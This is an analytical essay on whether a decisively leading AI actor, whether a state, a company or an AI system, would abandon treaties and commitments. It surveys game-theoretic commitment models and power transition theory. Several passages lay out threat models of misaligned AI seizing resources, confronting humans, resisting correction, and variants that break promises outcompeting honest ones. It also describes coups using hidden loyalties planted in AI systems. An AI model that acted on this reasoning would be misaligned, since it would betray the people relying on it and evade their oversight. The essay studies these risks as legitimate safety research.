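# Why a Decisively Leading AI Actor Might Discard Existing Rules and Commitments

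## What a decisive lead is and why the leader was expected to keep its own rules

Governments and companies make promises while they depend on other people. States sign treaties to gain allies and trade, and companies publish policies on how they will behave to win customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether an actor would keep such promises if it got so far ahead that it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. No state, company or AI system has yet held such a lead through AI, so all the evidence is indirect.

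*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a proposed treaty in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so the great powers would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. By the figure Finke uses, American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If that lead grew until China could never close it, the United States would still be a party to the treaty, but the penalty for ignoring it would probably be smaller. Reputation matters most to a state that still gains from trade with the others, and Finke considers it uncertain whether countries with advanced AI will keep gaining from trade with countries that lack it.

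### Who leads, and what binds the leader

Most writers on the subject picture the leader as a state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write about the US government even though private companies build the AI. They point out that the government can buy what the companies make and may develop closer ties with them in future. Foreign governments may see the companies as part of the state anyway.

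A developer could also hold the lead itself, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at practically all cognitive work, has to choose the document that sets how its systems behave. By default, the project's governing board would have final authority over that document and any change to it. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, the board could end up with power over everyone else unless other actors checked it in time. The AI system itself might also end up in the lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat this as the danger that older thinking about arms races leaves out.

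Evidence about one of these actors applies only partly to the others. A government can enforce rules on a developer through courts and police, but only other states can hold a state to account. For an AI system, much depends on the goals its training has produced, and Rendall and colleagues note that trainers reward a system's behavior while the reasons for that behavior remain largely unknown.

The constraints vary too. An actor sets some rules for itself. The main example in AI is a developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. The developer can amend that policy without asking anyone. A treaty or contract has other parties, who can object and retaliate. Law and property are different because everyone relies on them, including the leader, whose data centres and bank accounts they protect.

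An actor can also get rid of a rule without breaking it, which would mean doing what the rule forbids while it still applies. States often have a lawful way out. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw from a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision, but the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, so whether a state has left a treaty or broken it can be disputed. The Vienna Convention also has a clause on fundamental changes of circumstance, which applies only if the parties did not foresee the change and the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent. A state that had pulled ahead in AI would find it hard to argue that its lead was unforeseen if the treaty was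 about AI competition.

A leader can also escape a commitment by rewriting it or waiting for it to expire. In the agreement that Finke describes, the parties would raise the cap on computing power in steps, and a high enough cap would limit no one, even though no party had withdrawn. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* faults the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since then. A clean record of compliance is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if the actor let inconvenient commitments expire.

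### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all rivals combined and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term, now the usual one for this extreme case. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest's definition adds duration, requiring that the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Duration matters a lot for promises, because a state that expects to lose its lead in five years must also expect to deal again with any partners it cheats.

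People who expect AI to produce such a lead mostly expect it to come from weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that they expect sufficiently advanced AI to yield new offensive and defensive military technologies, and that some, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, think the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the leading country could instead reach a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without aggression or breaking any international norm, which would leave its treaty record intact.

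Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the probability above 50% that a country that alone develops superintelligence will then gain a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney concludes that other countries could not, by definition, meaningfully constrain the holder of such an advantage, and so could not hold it to treaties it had already signed.

The second step holds only because it is part of the definition. Whether any country would get that far ahead, and what it would then choose to do, remains open. Delaney's claim is about what others could enforce, but a country that nobody can force may still keep its word for its own reasons.

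Opinions on the first of those matters vary widely. A reader who had spent time on the same question replied to Delaney with an estimate below 10%. Neither number comes from a model, and the two are best read as summaries of a disagreement largely about nuclear weapons. The reader doubted that superintelligence could reliably destroy a rival's second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after an attack). In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the two scholars argue that even if AI made a first strike 95% effective, the remaining 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do the United States vast damage, and that most leaders would not take that gamble. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that better sensors would still have to pick out the noise of a submarine's engine through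 churning seawater.

The other side replies that physics is not the only thing that could change. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, so that the leading country could build what it needs for a disarming strike faster than its rivals could build countermeasures. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) offer a thought experiment about submarines. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, a navy would face a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast, and none of the senior security experts they interviewed expressed confidence in predicting how things will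 go.

Whether a lead is decisive also depends on its size. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* observes that there is no threshold at which a country automatically becomes supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before its rival. A rival whose systems stay nearly as good is unlikely to lose its standing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a leader could gain a large enough lead at all. At current levels of security, a state can steal a developer's models, and a rival that feared being dominated could sabotage or bomb the data centres.

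### When a lead lasts

A lead that lasts only a year or two would change little about the value of keeping promises. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, examines when economic forces make a lead permanent. Its model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they deploy AI, and the hardware they have to run it. Better AI encourages wider deployment, deployment yields experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and slow investment counteract these effects.

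The core of the model fits into two equations, if one leaves out hardware shortages and constant terms. Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in deployment, both on a logarithmic scale:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

Each λ is the rate at which one gap would grow by itself, and a negative λ means that the gap closes. The term β measures how much deployment improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology speeds up deployment. Even when both λ terms are negative, the gaps widen if βρ is larger than the product of the two λ terms. As an invented example, suppose that each gap would close by itself at 10% a year (λ = −0.1) and that the two gaps start out equal. If β and ρ are both 0.05, the lead shrinks at 5% a year. If both are 0.2, it grows at 10% a year.

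Ordinary feedback between use, income and investment can thus be enough to create a permanent lead, even without an intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with widely varying assumptions and found two patterns. In one, leads faded. In the other, even modest leads compounded into extreme dominance, and the follower's countermeasures worked far better early than late. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that the systems stay reliable and under control, so it shows what could happen but not how likely it is. It also leaves out motives, and Sytsma explicitly separates the capacity for dominance from the political intent to exercise it.

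### The satisfied leader of power transition theory

Long before AI became a concern, one influential school in international relations argued that the strongest state would want to keep the existing rules because they were its own.

A. F. K. Organski founded the school. He set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958) and later developed it with Jacek Kugler. Organski began from a hierarchy of states, whereas many theories of international politics begin from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. The dominant power is the strongest state in the hierarchy and usually the one that did most to write the rules. *Beyond Peace and War* (Rauch, 2015) describes how the dominant power and its allies hold outsized voting shares in international organisations, collect most of the benefits, and live under norms that favour them. States that are content with the order support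 it and share in the benefits. The dominant power can ignore complaints from weak states that are not content.

Economic growth upsets this because states industrialise at different speeds, and sooner or later one of them catches up with the dominant power. If the rising state resents the order, it now has the means to challenge it. Greve and Levy (2017), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, explain that the probability of a major war peaks once a dissatisfied challenger reaches parity, which theorists in this tradition set at 80% of the dominant power's strength. The challenger fights to change the rules so that its share of the benefits matches its new strength. Scholars call a state revisionist if it seeks to change the rules or the distribution of benefits in an existing order.

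In this account, only the challenger has a motive to overturn the order. Kugler and his co-author Douglas Lemke treated the dominant power as satisfied by definition because it made the order and presides over it. The assumption was hard to test because scholars had no good way to measure satisfaction. Greve and Levy review the attempts and find all of them inadequate. A common measure is how closely a rising state's alliances resemble those of the dominant power. As a critic in E-International Relations complains, many of these measures use the dominant state as the point of comparison, so they cannot detect a dominant state that has turned against its own order.

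A leader may not keep its own rules, because a state writes rules when it needs other states to accept them, and so makes concessions. If it later becomes strong enough not to need their acceptance, it gains little from those concessions and can demand better terms. Rauch adds that an order can drift away from its founder's intentions, and that a new ruling elite can bring new interests. The political scientist Steve Chan, whose work reviewers discuss in an H-Diplo/ISSF (2020) roundtable, calls it a common misapprehension that established powers always favour the status quo, and has collected evidence of revisionism by the United States.

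Dissatisfaction alone may not lead to action. Rauch distinguishes it from what he calls the will to power, a state's readiness to use its strength to shape the world around it. A dominant power that is dissatisfied with its order may try to remake it if it still has that will, or stop upholding it if it has lost the will.

It is doubtful how far any of this transfers to AI, because Organski and Kugler studied leaders whose margin was shrinking, whereas a decisive lead is a margin that has grown beyond challenge. Organski did think that concentrated power promotes peace, but a leader that no one can resist could discard every agreement it had made without starting a war.

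### Commitment, reputation, legitimacy and uncertainty

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states may fight even though both would be better off with a deal. Delaney illustrates the puzzle with two imaginary countries. If Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war against Weakville, both gain when Weakville hands over 80% of the expected spoils and nobody fights. Yet Weakville has little reason to hand anything over if Strongland can come back next year and demand the rest. In a commitment problem like this, a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot prove that it won't. Weakville needs a credible commitment, a promise it can believe because keeping it will still be in Strongland's interest or because breaking it will be impossible. Patell and Guest see two special difficulties when the side making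 the promise may gain a decisive advantage. Penalties that deter it today may be trivial once it is far stronger, which they call the power shift problem. Its aims may also change, because new leaders take over or power changes the old ones, which they call the type shift problem.

Reputation is the most familiar reason for keeping a promise that has become inconvenient. Scholars use the term "audience costs" for the penalties an actor faces, at home or abroad, when it is seen to break its word. Patell and Guest doubt that these would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and foreign governments can punish only a state that still has to deal with them. Patell and Guest accept that reputation would still matter somewhat, since a government might prefer admiration and prosperity to ruling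 the world as a tyrant.

An actor has legitimacy when others believe that its power or rules deserve obedience, so they comply without being forced. The contented states in Organski's hierarchy support the dominant power in this way. A leader that discarded the existing order would have to buy or compel the support it used to receive voluntarily. How much that matters depends on how easy it has become to compel others.

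The leader, like its rivals, may be unsure how far ahead it is or how long its lead will last. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, paper filters on American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that their monopoly was over. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point warns that AI is unlikely to offer any comparable way to detect a rival's progress. If a leading government suspects that its rivals will catch up, it has a reason to keep its commitments to them, because it will one day face them as equals, but also a reason to use its lead while it lasts.

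## Formal models of when a leader gains by breaking its word

Game theorists have long studied when an actor gains by keeping a promise, mostly with traders, lenders and rival states in mind. Their models represent governments, companies and AI systems as players that compare payoffs. Although these models cannot predict what a real leader will do, they show which quantities a prediction depends on. Several of those quantities change when one actor gets far ahead.

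### What future cooperation is worth

In a repeated game the same players meet again and again, so each can punish tomorrow what another does today. Suppose that breaking a promise brings a one-time gain $G$, and that the actor's partners then stop cooperating for good. Their cooperation was worth $b$ in every period. The discount factor $d$, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit of benefit in the next period. It is low for an actor that is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon. By breaking its word the actor loses $db + d^2b + d^3b$ and so on without end, which adds up to $db/(1-d)$. It therefore keeps its word when

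$$G \le \frac{d\,b}{1-d}$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $b = 10$, the right-hand side is 90, so the actor does not come out ahead by breaking its word for a gain of 50. If it becomes so powerful that its partners' cooperation is worth only 1 a period, the right-hand side drops to 9, and the same gain is enough to make breaking its word worthwhile. This is the simplest form of the power shift problem, in which the actor's incentives change even though its patience and goals stay the same.

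More patience can make up for some of this. With $b$ still at 1, a discount factor of 0.98 gives a limit of 49, just too low to stop a gain of 50, and 0.99 gives 99. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, relies on this patience to argue that even a superintelligence with no concern for people might leave them something. In the model, people produce a good the superintelligence wants, such as zinc, and nobody can punish the superintelligence or escape from it. In each period, the superintelligence can buy the zinc, tax it, or seize all of it. If it seizes everything, people lose their reason to produce, and there is permanently less to take.

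Let $S$ be the payoff from seizing everything once, $T$ the payoff from taxing in each period, and $s$ what the superintelligence can still take in each period after a seizure. Taxing is better when $d(S - s) \ge S - T$. This is the repeated-game condition again, with $S - T$ as the one-time gain and $T - s$ as the value of continued production. If $S$ is 100, $T$ is 20 and $s$ is 5, the superintelligence taxes as long as its discount factor $d$ is at least about 0.84. Thompson thinks it would easily be that patient, because a digital system has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

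The restraint that Thompson derives is not the same as keeping a promise, though. The superintelligence in this version of the model never buys anything, because it always gains more by taxing. It replaces property law with its own terms, which happen to leave people enough to keep working. The result also requires that people have something worth withholding. Thompson argues that they would, since even a system that is better than people at producing zinc has more valuable uses for its computing power. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, answers that this comparative advantage shows only that human work is worth something to the AI. For people to live as well as they did before AI, their work must be worth more than the resources they need for it.

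Cooperation in a repeated game also depends on partners being able to respond to a breach in a later period. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI agreements in which states verify one another's compliance but cannot physically prevent a breach. Such agreements would become unstable if states believed that breaking the rules at scale, even briefly, could win a decisive strategic advantage before anyone reacted. The prospect of losing future cooperation would then no longer deter a breach, because the other states could not punish the one that had won the advantage. In that case, how quickly partners can detect a breach and respond matters as much as how patient the actor is.

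### Doubt about the lead

So far the actor has known how strong it is. Suppose it is unsure, and that breaking a promise wins 100 if its lead is real and loses 400 if it is not, while keeping the promise is worth 0. If $q$ is the chance that the actor is wrong about its lead, breaking the promise is worth $100(1-q) - 400q$ on average. This is positive only when $q$ is below 20%, so the actor would break its word only if it were more than 80% sure of its lead.

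The chance of error an actor will accept when breaking its promise depends on what it expects to happen if it keeps it. If continued cooperation is worth 50, the actor breaks its promise only when the chance of error is below 10%. If it expects its rivals to overtake it and then treat it badly, keeping the promise might be worth −50, and it will accept a chance of error of up to 30%. The threshold differs because of how much the actor fears the future, since its evidence about its present strength is the same in each case.

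*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for an AGI that can stay peaceful or try to seize control. The AGI confronts people if doing so has the higher expected value. Human authorities can also trust the system or move against it. The paper likens the situation to an assurance game, in which peace and mutual attack are each stable if both sides expect them. An AGI that expects people to attack soon has less to gain by staying peaceful. Doubt about what the other side is about to do may therefore push a leader toward confrontation, even though doubt about its own strength restrains it.

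Whether a leader gains by breaking its word also depends on its attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, that strongly dislike taking risks. Such a system would not want to attempt a rebellion with any significant chance of failure. Forethought estimates that payments of around ten cents a day might be enough to make it prefer cooperation.

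### Why a fast shift in power defeats a bargain

Better information would not solve every problem of this kind. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studied states that know everything about each other. Most formal work at the time traced war to misjudgment, with each side offering too little because it was unsure of the other's strength or resolve. Powell thought this explanation was bizarre for some cases. In 1939 the British government became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew more certain of his aims.

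In Powell's model two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Either can go to war to lock in an expected share of everything still to come. War destroys part of the value, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer. But neither can bind its future self. Suppose that the first state is weak now and will be strong next period. To stop the second from attacking, it must offer at least what the second could win today. It can hand over the whole of today's benefit. As for later periods, it can credibly promise only what it would still be willing to give once it is strong. The bargain breaks down when

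$$d\,M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

Here $B$ is the total value of present and future benefits, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the amounts each state could lock in by fighting. The left-hand side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right-hand side is what the two states save by avoiding war. If the shift is larger than the saving, nothing the rising state can credibly offer is enough to prevent war.

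In an invented example, two states divide a benefit worth 1 per period, war destroys a fifth of that value, and the discount factor is 0.9. The rising state's chance of victory is about to jump from 40% to 80%. If the declining state fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning four fifths of the benefit, which is an expected 0.48 per period, or 4.8 in total. If it waits, the rising state will soon be able to win an expected 0.64 per period by force, so the declining state can get at most the whole benefit today and 0.36 in each later period, or 4.24 in total. The declining state therefore fights, even though an even split forever would have been worth 5 to each state, because the rising state would not settle for half once it became stronger.

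Whether the declining state attacks depends on the speed of the shift as well as its size. If the same shift of 40 points took ten periods, at four points each, the declining state would do better to wait, because the rising state could compensate it along the way. The decision also depends on how much war destroys. When the states are very patient and war destroys a fifth of the value, a sudden shift of more than 25 points is enough to cause war. If war destroyed half the value, no shift would be large enough. A rival that could sabotage a leader's AI programme with little harm to itself could therefore be provoked by a much smaller shift than one whose only means of setting the programme back was nuclear war.

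Powell's result is about why the rival attacks. Powell assumes that the stronger state will demand whatever its new strength can win, so the result is weak evidence about how a leader would behave. It is better evidence about what others may do because they expect the leader to make such demands.

In Mohseni's model, humanity is the declining state. After a first period of dealing with an AI, people can halt its development and keep the present terms, or let it grow more capable and bargain again from a weaker position. They halt if they expect the later terms to be worse than the present ones, even when some later agreement would have left both sides better off. Both sides could avoid this loss if the AI could commit now to how later gains would be divided. Mohseni points out that any such commitment would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whoever enforces it.

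A leader that tries to buy off a rival has a similar problem. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a technology race in which a leader could pay a laggard to stay out. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Paying everything in advance doesn't work either, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology instead can work, because a laggard that keeps learning can still threaten to rejoin the race. When the rewards of winning are high, such a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A leader with a decisive advantage would be well outside that range.

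In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't limit its own future power so that the problem never arises, and the same question applies to all these models. States have set up demilitarised zones to make surprise attacks harder, and have abandoned weapons programmes to avoid preventive wars. An AI leader that followed their example would have to give up some of the lead that made others doubt its promises.

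### A leader whose aims are hidden

Unlike Powell's model, in which the states have no secrets, Patell and Guest's assumes that the rival does not know what the leader wants. Chance first makes the leader either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader learns which. The leader then sends a signal of size $m$, which might be a public pledge that it would suffer for breaking. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which ends the game with each side losing $c$. If the rival stays peaceful, the leader obtains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it to destroy the rival's sovereignty. An aggressive leader values that outcome at $V_D$, and a restrained one values it at zero. If its sovereignty is destroyed, the rival loses $V_B$, which is greater than $c$.

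The signal's effect depends on when the leader pays $m$. If it pays only after breaking its promise, the signal ties its hands by lowering its payoff from breaking the promise. If it pays upfront, whatever happens later, the payment is a sunk cost. The leader's payoffs in the two cases are as follows.

| What happens | Penalty for breaking the promise | Sunk cost |
|---|---|---|
| The rival starts a preventive war | $-c$ | $-c - m$ |
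| An aggressive leader exploits its advantage | $V_D - m$ | $V_D - m$ |
| A restrained leader exploits its advantage | $-m$ | $-m$ |
| The leader keeps its promise | $0$ | $-m$ |

Solving such a game starts from the last move. An aggressive leader gets $V_D - m$ from breaking its promise and 0 from keeping it, so it keeps the promise only if the penalty $m$ is at least $V_D$. A restrained leader keeps it regardless. If the penalty is that large, the rival knows that neither type will attack and stays peaceful, so both types want to make the promise. The rival never learns which type it faces, but it doesn't need to. If the penalty is smaller, an aggressive leader makes the same promise, waits until it has the advantage and then breaks its word. With $V_D$ at 100 and a penalty of 60, it gains 40 by doing so.

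A sunk cost fails for a different reason. The leader has already paid $m$ by the time it decides, so $m$ cancels out of the comparison, and an aggressive leader will exploit its advantage however much it has spent. Nor does the payment show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would pay any amount that a restrained one would. Suppose that a war would cost each side 20. A restrained leader will pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive leader will pay up to 120, because it also gains dominance worth 100. Later costs fail in the same way if the leader must pay them whatever it has done.

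The sender with the worst intentions gains the most from having its reassurances believed, which reverses a familiar result about threats. A state that mobilises its troops shows that it cares about a dispute, because a state that cared less would not go to the expense. If Anyone Builds It's *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?* gives an informal version of this argument for an AI that is still weak enough to switch off. People cannot tell a system that will honour its promise from one that won't, so they treat both alike, and a system with inhumane aims has no incentive to keep its promise.

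The two types behave differently in one case. An aggressive leader may also fear that if it gains an advantage and doesn't use it, the rival might develop powerful AI of its own. Patell and Guest model this fear as a loss $r$, which only the aggressive type bears. If an aggressive leader makes the promise, it gets $V_D - m$ by later breaking it or $-r$ by keeping it. If it refuses to promise, the rival attacks and the leader gets $-c$. It refuses when both alternatives are at least as bad as war, which requires $m$ to be at least $V_D + c$ and $r$ to be at least $c$. With the numbers above, the penalty $m$ must be at least 120 and $r$ at least 20. Making the promise then identifies a leader as restrained, but this requires a larger penalty than before, and an aggressive leader chooses a preventive war over promising.

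Under proposals to place assets in escrow, the leader would get its assets back only if it kept its word, so the prospect of losing them could work as a penalty for breaking it.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

It is hard to ensure that even an aggressive leader keeps its word, but peace doesn't require it. The rival compares what it would lose by going to war with what it expects to lose by waiting. If war would mean a loss of 20 and subjugation a loss of 200, the rival will wait as long as it thinks the chance of subjugation is below 10%.

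Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to subjugate the rival. If the rival puts the first two at 50% each and the third at 20%, the chance of subjugation is 5%, and it does not attack. If it became certain of the first two, the chance would rise to 20% and it would attack, even though its opinion of American intentions had not changed. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs even less reassurance, because the promise only has to last until then.

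The same 10% limit appears in Patell and Guest's treatment of the type shift problem. Let $p$ be the probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival stays peaceful only if $p$ is at most $c/V_B$, again 20/200. With an election every four years, $p$ could easily be higher than that.

Patell and Guest apply the formula to the game with a penalty, but a penalty of at least $V_D$ would also restrain the aggressive type, so a change from one type to the other would make no difference. Drift matters if the rival is relying on the leader's character, or if the leader's new aims make dominance worth more to it than the penalty was set to offset.

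An actor's power can also grow faster than the penalty it faces. Mohseni measures the penalty people can impose on an AI as a fraction of what the AI can produce. If the AI's capability grows faster than the penalty, that fraction shrinks towards zero. Once an AI that does not care about people is fully independent of them, it will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if this fraction is larger than the share of resources they need.

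A company that became extremely rich would put the courts in a similar position. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI developers would commit in advance to donate a large share of any extraordinary profits. *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* doubts anyone could enforce it. The legal system has probably never handled a dispute in which one side could outspend the other by a million to one, so there is no evidence that it would cope. A reply in the same discussion suggests the advantage might level off, because beyond some point extra money buys little more in court.

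### What the models leave out

Patell and Guest's game has only two types of leader, and a penalty either restrains the aggressive one or does not. Real leaders could value dominance at any level. Suppose the rival thinks every value of $V_D$ from 0 to 200 is equally likely. A penalty of 100 would then restrain half the possible leaders, and reducing the risk that the leader breaks its word to 10% would take a penalty of 180. Credibility becomes a matter of degree, and removing the last of the risk requires a penalty large enough to restrain the most ambitious leaders.

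The game also makes exploitation all or nothing. A real leader could demand better terms of trade, shut out inspectors, or declare that a clause no longer applies. The superintelligence in Thompson's model and the rising state in Powell's both take more without taking everything. A single large penalty is a poor defence against small breaches. If it applies only to flagrant breaches, the leader can keep its own just short of flagrant. If it applies to any breach, a leader that has already committed a small one faces no further penalty for a large one.

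American war powers show how a government can act without triggering a legal limit. US law sets a 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress has not authorised. As Patell and Guest recount, the executive branch has argued that some operations, including the 2011 air strikes in Libya, were not "hostilities" and so were not subject to the limit. They warn that a bill defining significant conflict as more than a week of combat by members of the armed forces could miss an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

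Treating a state as a single person hides other problems. Powell describes a route to war that this assumption rules out, in which factions inside a state cannot commit to a division of the benefits at home and their struggle leads to conflict abroad. If the public bears the burden of sanctions while a president enjoys the dominance, a penalty that outweighs $V_D$ for the country may also be too small to deter the president. Divided government can make a promise stronger, since a leader who wants to break it must also overcome a legislature with a real say over the use of force. Two fixed types and a unitary state are simplifications better suited to a crisis that lasts a few weeks than to a lead in AI, which might take years to build, with governments changing in the meantime.

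An AI system may be even less of a single actor than a state, because developers copy, modify and retire it. Mohseni models a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources spread faster. If one variant leaves people a tenth of its resources and another leaves them nothing, the second takes over unless its expected loss from sanctions is at least a tenth of its resources. Monitors that catch it half the time and confiscate a tenth of what it has would impose an expected loss of only a twentieth, so it would still take over. An AI that intends to keep its word could therefore be displaced by variants of itself that don't.

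### When a promise costs almost nothing

The models so far focus on how little a dominant actor would lose by breaking its word. But it might also gain very little, because an actor that already has nearly everything gives up only a small part of it by keeping a promise.

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued along these lines since at least 2018. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he compares an economy that grows by 50% with one that grows a thousandfold, and plots both on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of wealth counts the same. Suppose two parties begin with one unit each. After 50% growth there are three units in total, so an equal split gives each party about 0.6 of a doubling, while taking everything gives one party about 1.6. After thousandfold growth, an equal split gives each party about 10 doublings, and taking everything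 gives one party about 11.

To combine these figures with doubt about the lead, suppose a failed attempt to take everything would put the actor back where it started. After growth of 50%, the attempt is worth making even if the chance of failure is as high as 63%. After thousandfold growth, a chance of failure above 9% deters it. In a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler adds that some desires can be fully satisfied and that information can be shared without anyone having less of it. Both would further reduce the incentive to fight over resources.

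Others use the same reasoning to argue that people could make credible promises to AI systems. Forethought thinks a promise of ten cents a day would be credible because any competent AI would know how little it would cost to keep. According to a comment on *Making deals with early schemers*, a tiny fraction of all future wealth would be enough to buy off AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but get less and less out of additional resources.

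The argument is strongest when the leader could still fail. If success is certain, eleven doublings are still better than ten, and even a small gain is enough reason to break a promise if the leader has no reason to keep it. Being able to keep a promise while giving up little matters only to an actor that already has some reason to keep it, such as a lingering risk, a liking for honesty, or some concern for the people on the other side. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepts that a vastly superior AI could ensure humanity's survival while giving up very little, but notes that this helps only if the AI cares enough not to let people die out. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, doubts that an AI would value promise-keeping for its own sake.

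How much concern would be enough depends on whether the leader's wants can be satisfied. Mohseni derives a minimum for an AI that no longer depends on people. Let $\alpha$ be the weight that it gives to human welfare, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning that it wants nothing else. Let $\kappa$ be what it could produce for its own goals with all the world's resources, and $x$ the share that people need in order to live as well as they did before AI. In Mohseni's units that standard of living is worth about 0.63, and the AI leaves people better off than before only if

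$$\alpha \ge \frac{\kappa x}{\kappa x + 0.63}$$

If people need a tenth of the resources and $\kappa$ is 10, the AI must give human welfare a weight of at least 0.61. If $\kappa$ rises to 1,000, the minimum is 0.994. But if the same technology also makes people a hundred times more productive, so that they need only a thousandth of the resources, the minimum falls back to 0.61. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the minimum rises unless human needs shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources grow. Mohseni thinks they might not, since people will always need some land, food and energy, while an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources. Using Drexler's logarithmic scale amounts to assuming that the leader's wants are not open-ended.

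Keeping some promises requires a large sacrifice however rich the leader is. People may want the ability to correct an AI as well as a comfortable life. Mohseni finds that an AI will preserve that ability only if it has some concern for people, even if its own wants are limited, because accepting correction means giving up more than resources. Wealth also doesn't end competition for status, since only one actor can be first, although Drexler thinks great absolute wealth would make the rivalry less intense.

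For a state, the main sacrifice in keeping its promise is likely to be security. A government with a decisive lead could easily spare the resources to let its rival prosper. But a prosperous rival might one day build powerful AI of its own, a risk that Patell and Guest represent by $r$, and the leader would face this risk for as long as it kept its promise.

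## Arguments about an actor that no longer needs human cooperation

Much of the cooperation a leader needs comes from its own people. A president needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to sign papers, and a chief executive needs engineers to turn up for work. Any of them can refuse to help break the law. AI could do their work instead, so that their refusal would no longer stop the leader, and an AI system that was itself in the lead might not need people at all.

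### Replacing the people who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, which spreads power through society. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson and colleagues ask what would change if AI surpassed the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

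They also estimate how much of this labour one company could command. The research group Epoch forecasts that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies at once, all working around the clock.

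A leader could use such a workforce to seize power in several ways. A head of state, who is often the formal head of the armed forces, has a plausible reason to ask that military robots follow presidential orders, and could end up with an army loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached the systems the army buys. A small group with sole access to the strongest models could hack the army's robots or secretly build its own. None of them would need to control all the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

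In one of their scenarios, a company automates its research and then its factories. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robot workforce to build swarms of small drones and neutralise key officials. Today a company that loses such a case complies, partly because its staff would not fight the police on its behalf.

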